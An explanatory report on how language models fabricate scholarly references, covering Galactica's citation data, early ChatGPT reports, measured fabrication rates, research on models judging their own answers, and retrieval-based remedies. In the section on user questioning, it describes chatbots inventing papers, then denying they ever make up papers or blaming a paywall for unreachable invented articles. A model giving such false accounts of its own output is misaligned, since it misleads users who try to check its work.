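An appendix separates the two kinds of wrong answer, which the main results combine. Taylor and colleagues had considered identifying each paper by a code of letters and digits instead of its title. To compare the two formats, they trained one 6.7-billion-parameter model on each and tested both models on 1,705 methods and 4,735 datasets from machine learning. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and "hallucinated", and grouped them by how often the right paper was cited in their data.

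These are the results for the model that used titles:

| Times cited | Methods: correct | Methods: incorrect | Methods: hallucinated | Datasets: correct | Datasets: incorrect | Datasets: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 36.1% | 62.5% |
| 2–4 | 30.4% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 5.0% | 35.8% | 59.2% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 34.2% | 29.5% | 15.4% | 34.8% | 49.7% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 37.5% | 36.8% |
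| 25–49 | 53.4% | 37.9% | 8.7% | 44.6% | 28.0% | 27.4% |
| 50–99 | 64.8% | 25.3% | 9.9% | 58.6% | 23.6% | 17.7% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 27.1% | 8.3% | 65.5% | 27.8% | 6.7% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% |

Taylor and colleagues do not define "hallucinated". Since they list it separately from "incorrect", it most likely means a title that matches no paper in their collection. A few of these titles could belong to real papers missing from the collection.

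With that reservation, the table is a November 2022 measurement of fabricated references that covers thousands of cases. The model invented a title more than half the time for papers cited only once, but hardly ever for the most-cited papers. Kandpal and colleagues found the same dependence on repetition for trivia questions that month. Repetition does not explain everything, though. When the right paper had between 10 and 24 citations, the model invented a title for 16% of methods but 37% of datasets.

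The model that used codes hallucinated much less often. When the right paper was cited once, its hallucination rate was 3.5% for methods and 11.5% for datasets, compared with 54.5% and 62.5% for the model that used titles. But it gave the right paper for only 1.8% of those methods, compared with 13.8% with titles, and nearly all its other answers were incorrect. Using codes had mostly replaced invented papers with irrelevant real ones. A title consists of ordinary words, so a model with only a vague record of a paper can combine them into a new title that suits the subject. The words also help it recall the right title. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they were more accurate overall, but acknowledged that they were "more prone to hallucination error at lower scales".

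The paper gives no such breakdown for the 120-billion-parameter model, which was more accurate and so had fewer chances to invent references. The table also can't be converted into a single rate, because it doesn't give the number of cases in each group. The test required a citation every time, so the model could not decline to give one.

Among Galactica's limitations, Taylor and colleagues list a different problem with citations, a bias towards popular papers. They compared how often the papers that Galactica named were cited with how often the correct papers were, and found that small models chose popular papers too often. The bias shrank as the models grew, but some remained in the largest one, which the researchers concluded probably needed additions before use in a real product. They do not mention invented papers under this heading. In a separate entry on future work, they write that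 language models need a way to verify that their output is correct, and that this is critical for real products.

Two samples of Galactica's writing in the appendix illustrate how a paper's fame affects the accuracy of its citation. An encyclopedia article on a component of the transformer ends with references to the papers that introduced the transformer and BERT, both with complete and correct author lists. A literature survey on self-supervised learning, a less settled subject, credits multi-task learning to "Caruana, 2017", though Rich Caruana's well-known paper on it is from 1997.

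### The demo and its withdrawal

Along with the paper, Meta put a version of Galactica online for anyone to try. The demo warned visitors that the model might hallucinate. Within two days, scientists had posted so many examples of false output that Meta took it down. (Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, say that it lasted three days, which is also right if one counts both the first day and the last.)

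Vice reported that some of the citations named real authors but led to research papers and software repositories that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, was among those who found nonexistent papers. He tried several topics and wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Black also predicted that researchers would be cited for papers they had never written, and that other authors would copy these citations into their own papers. Black thought a notice about hallucinations was not enough to prevent this.

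Other critics had broader objections. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, found that 85% of Galactica's article about him was wrong. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that a language model has no access to truth, only to information about how words are distributed in its training data. Snoswell and Burgess asked Galactica about their own fields and found that it used the right technical terms but mixed up related algorithms. They concluded that its explanations were useless if only an expert could tell whether they were right.

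In a public statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback, announced that it had "paused" the demo, and said that researchers could still get the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that it was no longer possible to have fun by "casually misusing" the demo. His more substantial argument was that Galactica was a demonstration, not a finished product, and was meant to assist scientists as a driving assistant helps a driver.

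The Decoder partly agreed with Meta. It pointed out that scientists without access to Galactica would probably use ordinary language models, which might be even less accurate. Powerful models had also been freely available for some time without causing the feared flood of fake news.

The comparison with a driving assistant is weak for references, because a driver can see when the car is leaving its lane, while a scientist has to leave the program and look up a plausible title with a real author's name to find out that it is false. The critics' examples, however, are weak evidence of how often Galactica invented references. People posted striking outputs, and nobody counted, apart from Marcus, whose figure covers all the claims in a single article. Meta's appendix had better evidence on how often Galactica's training method produced invented papers, but the press reports did not mention it.

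### ChatGPT's first weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta withdrew Galactica. Within days, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported the same flaw in ChatGPT.

In *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references*, the user msravi asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists and received five titles, each with an author and a link. msravi, who had found little through Google, was delighted until all five turned out to be false. Several of the names belong to real people, including the mathematician Peter J. Cameron, but the titles are not among their publications. The last link appears to lead to a work called "Mathematics of Lists and Trees" but opens a paper on grain mixes for subgrade layers, because the site uses only the number in the address and ignores the words.

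msravi's check resembles Basbøll's: one request, five references, and a search for each. It does not establish a rate either, but it reached a much larger audience, and the replies show how much that audience already knew. One of the first explained that the effect was called hallucination and that OpenAI was well aware of it. Another quoted OpenAI's notice about plausible but incorrect answers, together with the three reasons why they were hard to fix.

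One commenter replied that training encourages guessing because correct guesses are reinforced, which is close to the argument that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025. Another, radford-neal, explained why a model might fail to say "I don't know" at the right times, or might say it at the wrong ones. There are only a few ways to admit ignorance, but a correct answer to a complicated question can begin in many ways, so its probability is divided among many openings. Each opening may be less likely than "I don't know" even when the model has the answer.

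The same commenter raised a problem with imitation much like the one Gao had described in 2021. Not everyone in the thread was well informed, and some suggested fixes that others immediately rejected. But anyone who read the thread in December 2022 would have learned that ChatGPT invents references and attaches real authors' names to them, and roughly why it does so.

### January to May 2023

The early reports of 2023 came from people who knew a subject well enough to recognize the mistakes. On 21 January, *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, a blog post by Hickman and another economist, described several tests in economics.

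The accuracy of ChatGPT's references depended heavily on the question. When asked to summarize behavioral economics, it correctly cited Kahneman and Tversky's "Prospect Theory" and Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, two of the best-known works in the field. When asked how experimenters measure attitudes to risk, it gave one relevant reference and one to a real paper on a different subject. It also got the authorship of John Pratt's "Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large" wrong, changed a word in the title of a paper by Vernon Smith, and credited Smith's paper to Charlie Plott.

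Asked a much narrower question, about whether price bubbles form in markets for perishable assets, ChatGPT cited two papers, both invented. When told so, it apologized and cited two more. These are only a few examples, but they follow the same pattern as the Galactica appendix. ChatGPT cited famous works correctly, made errors in moderately known ones, and invented references where there was little or no literature to recall. Hickman also noted that correct references make the false ones next to them more believable.

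Proving that a paper does not exist can take several steps. In the blog post *GPT-3 is hallucinating again*, the writer asked the model for the digital object identifiers of some articles on higher education, but a reference manager could not find them. The writer then logged in to the publisher's website through a university network and opened the issue of *Studies in Higher Education* that the model had cited, but found neither the article nor its author. In hindsight, the references looked odd because every article had a single author and every author was a doctor.

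By March, medical researchers were reporting the same combination of real authors, suitable titles and credible journals in ChatGPT's answers. Athaluri and colleagues' study followed in April. Their claim to know of no earlier check covered only ChatGPT, so it does not conflict with Meta's count for Galactica five months earlier.

### Fabrication rates from 2023 to 2026

Walters and Wilder published the most useful of the early counts in September 2023. The 636 references came from short literature reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on the same 42 topics. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. The share of references that were both real and free of such errors was therefore

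GPT-3.5: 0.45 × 0.57 = 26%

GPT-4: 0.82 × 0.76 = 62%

The next table puts these figures beside other counts.

| Model | References tested | Share that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 6.7 billion parameters | Papers that introduced a method, cited once | 54.5% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion parameters | Papers that introduced a method, cited 500 times or more | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 115 references, in the study that Emsley cites | 47% |
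| GPT-3.5 | Literature reviews on 42 topics | 55% |
| GPT-4 | Literature reviews on the same 42 topics | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 274,000 references for 10,000 papers | 50–60% |

Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were compared on the same task, and the results show a large improvement within a few months. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 but did about three times worse, probably more because of the task than the model. It had to supply about 27 references for each paper, and most fields have far fewer famous works on a narrow topic. The same model can therefore seem much more reliable to someone who asks for two standard works on a subject than to someone who asks for a full bibliography.

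More recent tests often give the model a search engine and tend to count errors of every kind. Rao and Callison-Burch collected references in 2026 from three models with web search, and 49% had at least one mistake. Walters and Wilder's figures for GPT-4 imply a lower rate, 38%, but those figures cover only fabrications and substantive errors. The 2026 test counted an entry as wrong if a single field was wrong, and it deliberately included papers too new for the models to have learned, so the higher rate does not mean that models have become worse.

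## Whether a model can tell that its own reference is false

A user who doubts a reference can ask the chatbot whether the work exists. The reply is useful only if the model's internal calculations differ between real and invented works, and if the model reports that difference when asked an ordinary question such as "Is this paper real?" By the end of 2022, researchers had shown that a large model's probabilities often separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and that a model could learn to state its confidence. But the main experiments used trivia, arithmetic and code, not references.

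### The probability that an answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, July 2022) examined how well models from the AI company Anthropic could judge their own answers. The largest model had 52 billion parameters.

The researchers first tested the models on multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A request for papers on a subject nobody has written about is similar, because the correct answer is that there are none.

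The researchers tested a model on its own answers by first asking it a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then put the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability that the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True).

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference was larger for larger models.

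Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it would accept and reject. The same difficulty could affect references, since the titles a model invents are ones its probabilities favor.

The model judged its own answers better when the prompt also contained several of its other answers to the same question. In one example, the model had to judge whether James Monroe was the third US president, given a list that named Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Seeing the other answers helped mainly when answers were short.

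Most of these models had been trained only to predict text. The researchers also looked briefly at a version fine-tuned on human ratings, as ChatGPT was, and its probabilities appeared very poorly calibrated because they were far too extreme. Dividing the model's scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed this. The adjustment turns a 95% probability for one of two options into 76%. The fine-tuned model's scores therefore still contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might cause problems that this adjustment can't fix.

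### Predicting which questions a model can answer

P(True) evaluates an existing answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They generated 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of 67%. They then tested the trained model on other kinds of task.

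In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher prediction than one it usually can't, so guessing scores 0.5. The error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, so always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25.

| Task | Ranking, trained on trivia | Error, trained on trivia | Ranking, trained on four tasks | Error, trained on four tasks |
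|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

(The four training tasks were the first four in the table. The errors for word problems look better than they should, because the model got most of these problems wrong and gave them low predictions.)

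After training on trivia alone, the model ranked questions better than chance on every task, but its percentages were often badly off. It gave low predictions to nearly all the story completions, and its error on them was larger than if it had predicted 50% every time. It was underconfident on most new tasks. Training on all four tasks made it overconfident on word problems instead. A confidence score that works for trivia may therefore not work for references, even though both depend on recalling facts.

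The model may also have learned which questions are hard for anyone, rather than which ones it could answer itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

### Stating confidence in words

The probabilities in these experiments are internal to the model, and ChatGPT did not show them to its users. Two months before these experiments, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model to write its confidence after each answer, either as a percentage or as a word such as "medium". They knew of no earlier model that had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language.

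They used about 10,000 additions and subtractions for training. The target for each was GPT-3's success rate on problems of the same type, so a problem that GPT-3 would have found easy could get a low target because similar ones were hard. Then they tested the model on other arithmetic. Each answer received a penalty:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer with 50% confidence gets a penalty of 0.25. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the average penalty was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did no better than a constant confidence (0.155 against 0.153). Using the probability of the answer's tokens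 instead gave a lower penalty of 0.104.

Lin and colleagues preferred stated confidence because a claim can be worded in many ways, and its probability is split among them. This is less of a problem for a reference, since a title has only one correct wording.

The experiment shows that GPT-3 could learn to report some of its uncertainty, at least about arithmetic. It does not show that a chatbot without this training would do so. *Navigating the Grey Area* (February 2023) found that GPT-3 had only a limited ability to do this after being trained to use everyday expressions of doubt and certainty. After it learned to add phrases of doubt, its answers were right 74% of the time with such a phrase and 83% without one. After it learned to add phrases of certainty, accuracy was 79% either way, so a confident phrase did not indicate whether the answer was right.

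### What chatbots replied when users asked

Users who questioned ChatGPT about its references in early 2023 got contradictory replies. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Davis (2023) describes asking it whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT said that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science had found 9% more citations for tweeted articles. Davis, who had studied the subject for years, searched for the study for 20 minutes and wrote to an editor at *Science*, the association's magazine, who had not heard of it either. When Davis asked for the source, ChatGPT apologized and said it could not find any such study.

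The next day, a reader named Natan Slifkin reported the opposite in a comment on Davis's post. ChatGPT had cited several papers that did not exist, and when Slifkin asked whether it had made them up, it replied that it never made up papers. (The lawyer in *Mata* put a similar question to ChatGPT about *Varghese*.)

*GPT-3 is hallucinating again* contains the most elaborate defense of an invented reference. When the writer told GPT-3 that its article identifiers led nowhere, it answered that the user could not open the articles because they were behind a paywall. Many real articles are, so this answer could persuade someone without a university subscription to stop looking. When the writer repeated the exchange to take screenshots, GPT-3 apologized and promised to correct the mistake. The post has no date, so it can't count as evidence of what people knew before 2023. Davis's and Slifkin's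 reports date from January 2023, which is also too late.

An apology is not good evidence that the model has detected its error. Another of Davis's readers pointed out that the training text contains disputes in which an author apologizes, so an apology is a likely continuation after a challenge. In Hickman's economics example, ChatGPT apologized and then invented more papers. To find out whether ChatGPT is more likely to admit an error when a reference is false, a user would also have to challenge correct references and see whether ChatGPT withdraws them.

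The explanations that follow an apology are no more reliable. ChatGPT's explanation to Davis was that its knowledge ended in 2021. That could account for an outdated answer, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT cited a study that never existed.

Later chatbots may be able to identify a false reference by looking it up instead of judging their own memory. In Tax Research UK's *chat gpt a word of warning* (2025), a blogger describes asking ChatGPT for articles from the blog and checking three that looked wrong. None existed, and ChatGPT confirmed this for each one when the blogger asked. Its reply mentioned a thorough search, so it may have looked the articles up.

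Models still sometimes misreport whether they can answer a question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal. When the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question, it replied that it did not. When asked another question directly, the model said it did not know, but it gave a detailed wrong answer to the version that asked whether it knew. These are selected examples, but they show that the mismatch can go in either direction.

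### Asking for the authors instead

The first systematic test on references, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, May 2023), used an idea from police interviews. Witnesses who are making up a story may all answer yes to a leading question, but they are less likely to agree on details if the police interview them separately. Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, later worked on the theorems about unavoidable hallucination.

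Agrawal and colleagues asked each model to list five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for every title in quotation marks and classified it as invented if there were no results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing result on at least 99. The method checked only titles, so a reference with a real title but errors elsewhere would have counted as real.

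The researchers then asked the model that had produced the title two kinds of questions. The direct question was whether the work exists. They asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. They tried the question alone, then with a note that a language model had generated the title, and then with that note and a list of the other titles from the same answer.

The indirect question was who wrote the work. They asked it three times in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier answer in the conversation is likely to repeat it. The same model then compared each pair of author lists and estimated the overlap as a percentage:

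score = (overlap of 1 and 2 + overlap of 1 and 3 + overlap of 2 and 3) ÷ 3

One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered that the paper exists when asked directly. When asked three times for the authors, it named Mark Braverman and three others first, then Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, then Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff. No name occurs twice, so the overlap between each pair of lists is 0%, and the score, which is the average overlap, is also 0%. If the first two lists had been identical and the third had shared half their names, the score would have been (100 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3, or 67%.

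The table combines results for the three OpenAI models in the paper's first version with results for Meta's Llama 2 models, which were added in a later version.

| Model | Invented titles | How well the questions worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct and indirect questions both worked well |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | The indirect question worked best |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Little effect, though the indirect question helped most |
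| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | The indirect question worked best |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 76.7% | Little effect, though a direct question helped most |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 68.3% | The worst results, though a direct question helped most |

For GPT-4, a real title scored higher than an invented one about 89% of the time with the simplest direct question and 88% with the indirect one. Agrawal and colleagues found most of the direct questions of little use for ChatGPT. Averaging the scores from both kinds of question gave the best results for every model.

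These percentages measure how well the model's answers rank real titles above invented ones. GPT-4 could answer yes to most invented titles and still score well if it answered yes even more often to real ones. A user who asks once and gets a "yes" therefore learns much less than the researchers did from ten answers and a comparison with other titles. GPT-4 was not released until March 2023, and the direct question was far less useful on the two models closest to those the public could use in 2022.

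The indirect question fails to detect an invented reference when the model gives the same authors every time. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. This is a particular problem because many invented titles combine parts of real ones. The test also rejects real works whose authors the model can't recall.

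Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination may be partly a problem of how models generate text, because the models already contain the information needed to reject many invented titles. This conclusion is convincing for GPT-4, but less so for the models on which neither question worked. The researchers call their method only partially reliable and too expensive for practical use, and note that checking an index of publications would be more accurate.

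### Familiar names inside the model

Later researchers looked for signs of error inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small open models from Google and Meta for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

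One component was active almost exclusively on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". To test whether these components affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength. When they strengthened the component for unknown names, the smallest Google model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the component for known names, the model made up an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

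The researchers found both components in the version of the model that only predicts text, and the same components controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning apparently led the model to use a signal it already had. Earlier models may have contained similar signals, but the researchers did not examine those models.

The model had the signal but did not report it reliably. When the researchers asked the yes-or-no question "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards yes even for unknown names. Strengthening the components shifted the answer only slightly. This fits the experience of users who asked ChatGPT whether a paper was real and were told it was.

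In 2025, Anthropic traced a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations with users, a group of components that favor declining to answer is active by default, and components that respond to familiar names suppress it. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologizes and declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the components for known answers, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

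The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, whose 2015 blog post recorded the invented Yahoo address, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, the model replied that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the components for known names and answers. When the researchers suppressed these components strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

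The same failure could help explain why fabricated references so often name prominent authors, since a well-known name may keep the model from refusing even when it can't recall any paper by that person. But this is an inference from one question about one author, and the researchers had to change the components far beyond their normal strength to alter the model's replies.

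## Search and quoted evidence as a remedy

A chatbot connected to a search engine can look a paper up instead of recalling it. A program sends a query and adds the retrieved documents to the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer and cites the documents it used.

The retrieved documents exist before the model writes anything, so ordinary software can copy their titles and addresses into the list of references. This rules out fabricated references and most corrupted ones. If the model writes the reference itself, it can still get a detail wrong or name a work from memory that the search did not return. Retrieval helps least with misused references, because a real document may not support the sentence that cites it.

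### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The better the two lists matched, the more weight the passage received. BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, then read the question together with each of the best few passages. The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over those passages:

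P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.7 and makes the answer "1926" 90% likely, while another has a weight of 0.3 and makes it 20% likely. The overall probability of "1926" is 0.63 + 0.06, or 69%.

On a standard set of questions, the system got 44.5% right. Roberts and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model, which answered from memory, got 36.6%.

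The model still drew on its memory when it had retrieved passages, however. When none of those passages contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. When it wrote a quiz clue naming two of Ernest Hemingway's novels, it relied on a particular passage for the first token of each title but much less for the rest. BART could complete "The Sun" as *The Sun Also Rises* without any passage. This does no harm with a famous novel, but a model that completes the title of an obscure paper from memory could corrupt the reference even with the correct record in its prompt.

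### Fewer false statements in conversation

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) applied the method to chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. People rated 100 replies from each system, in conversations about topics absent from the training conversations. The table gives the share of replies that contained something false and the share that contained some correct knowledge.

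| System | Passages retrieved | Something false | Some correct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| Considers one passage at a time for the whole reply | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% |
| Can draw on a different passage for each token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% |
| Can draw on a different passage for each token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% |
| Combines all the passages | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% |
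| Combines all the passages | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

In one example, BART generated the false statement that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, its output gave the correct year, 1977, and the correct nationality.

Retrieving 25 passages instead of 5 led to more false statements, apparently because the model mixed up facts from different documents. The raters were researchers from the laboratory that ran the study, and BART was far smaller than GPT-3, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the drop from 68% is too large for these weaknesses to explain. By April 2021, there was good evidence that retrieval greatly reduced invention but did not eliminate it.

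### WebGPT's browser

The next systems also showed readers where their information came from. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of what was on the screen and replied with a command, such as sending a query to Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it quoted a passage, the software recorded the extract with the page's title and domain name, so these details came from the web page rather than the model's memory. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the extracts.

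OpenAI trained the system on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser, and on people's choices between pairs of answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Most of the questions came from Reddit, and evaluators preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 54% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with about 21% for GPT-3's best result in Lin and colleagues' tests.

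The references also helped the human raters, who could check whether the quoted passage supported each claim instead of researching it themselves. Nakano and colleagues consider this much easier and less open to disagreement.

WebGPT's developers did not directly measure how often it made things up, because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot. They report that its remaining fabrications were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. WebGPT also sometimes trusted bad sources. When asked whether making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

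### LaMDA's second draft

Google's dialogue model LaMDA wrote a draft from memory and then checked it by searching. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, give the example of a question about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA wrote in its draft that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. But Miró was active only until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names twice and found nothing to support the claim. It replaced the claim with a remark about Gascoigne's Japanese flower arrangements and added a link to a page in a gallery's online catalogue.

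Crowdworkers judged LaMDA's replies in 784 test conversations. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. Thoppilan and colleagues also report a "citation accuracy" of 65%, which is the share of replies that gave the web addresses of their sources when they should have. It does not measure whether the cited pages supported the claims.

### GopherCite's quotations and its option to decline

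*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google, read long extracts from the results, and wrote a claim followed by the title of a page and a quotation from that page.

Even with the retrieved document in its input, the fine-tuned model produced quotations that matched the source word for word only about three quarters of the time. To guarantee exact quotations, the researchers used ordinary software to restrict the model, inside a quotation, to text that appeared in the document.

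Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. Answers and passages chosen by people passed on 83.5% of the factual questions.

GopherCite could also decline to answer. A reward model scored each answer together with its quotation, and the system returned "I don't know" if the score was below a chosen threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, about 90% of its factual answers and 80% of its explanations passed. The table converts these figures into outcomes per 100 questions.

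| Questions | Answers that passed | Answers that failed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Factual, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

By declining to answer some factual questions, GopherCite avoided 13 bad answers but lost 17 good ones. For explanations, it avoided 19 bad answers and lost 11 good ones. A developer could change this balance by moving the threshold for declining. The reward model's scores were a better basis for declining than the probabilities that GopherCite gave to its own answers. OpenAI later gave the loss of good answers as a reason why ChatGPT's errors were hard to fix.

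An answer supported by a quotation could still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters considered 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Its answer to what drinking Red Bull gives you was "wings", with a quotation from a page about the company's slogan. Its answer to what firemen do to houses containing controversial books was "burn them", with a quotation from a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

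Menick and colleagues trace part of the problem to the requirement to quote something. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. Similarly, if a user requests papers on a subject nobody has studied, there are no papers to cite.

### Citations that lend unearned authority

The developers of both systems warned that references could make readers too trusting. Nakano and colleagues write that WebGPT's answers appear more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because they contain citations. WebGPT makes fewer errors than GPT-3, but people already tend to rely too much on automated systems and might accept its errors more readily.

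Training could make this worse because the raters rewarded references that convinced them, which encouraged the model to pick convincing sources over representative ones. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question.

Menick and colleagues similarly note that a cited scientific study can look persuasive to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it. GopherCite also wrote its claim before it chose the quotation, and its developers did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected what led the model to make the claim. Both groups suggested having a second model look for evidence against each answer, but neither had built one.

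These warnings concern real sources, but a fabricated reference makes an answer seem just as authoritative to a reader who does not look it up. By March 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had therefore described in print much of what makes invented references persuasive.

### The debate over replacing search engines

Other researchers wanted to do away with the search engine. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rethinking Search*, a proposal from Google Research, that people with a question would rather consult an expert than read a ranked list of documents. Language models can write an answer directly, but the paper calls them "dilettantes" because they tend to hallucinate and cannot justify what they write by referring to the documents they were trained on.

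Metzler and colleagues attribute many of these faults to the way the models learn. Training teaches the models which words follow one another, but not which document a statement came from, who wrote it or how authoritative it is. Metzler and colleagues propose a single model that would also learn this information and replace the search index. Such a model could combine many documents into one answer and support each statement with a reference, as a good Wikipedia article does.

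Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, and the linguist Emily Bender replied the following year in *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022). They argue that such systems can harm how people verify information, learn to judge sources and come across things they were not looking for. MIT Technology Review (2022) quotes Bender's view that the all-knowing computer of *Star Trek* "is not what we can provide and not what we need", so better technology would not answer the whole objection.

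The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) gives Bender's example of a friend who waited a long time on the phone for a nurse. The nurse could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Bender pointed out that a page of links would have quickly shown that there were different plans. Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search* (2021) had warned that instant answers from language models could reduce trust.

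Metzler and colleagues were right that a list of links leaves most of the work to the user, but removing the index, as they proposed, would remove the guarantee that a cited work exists. Galactica, which Meta compared favorably with search systems in November 2022, took a similar approach and invented papers.

### ChatGPT without search

OpenAI launched ChatGPT that same month without a search tool, nearly a year after publishing WebGPT. At the launch, it gave three reasons why wrong answers were hard to fix. All three concern training, so they do not explain why OpenAI left search out.

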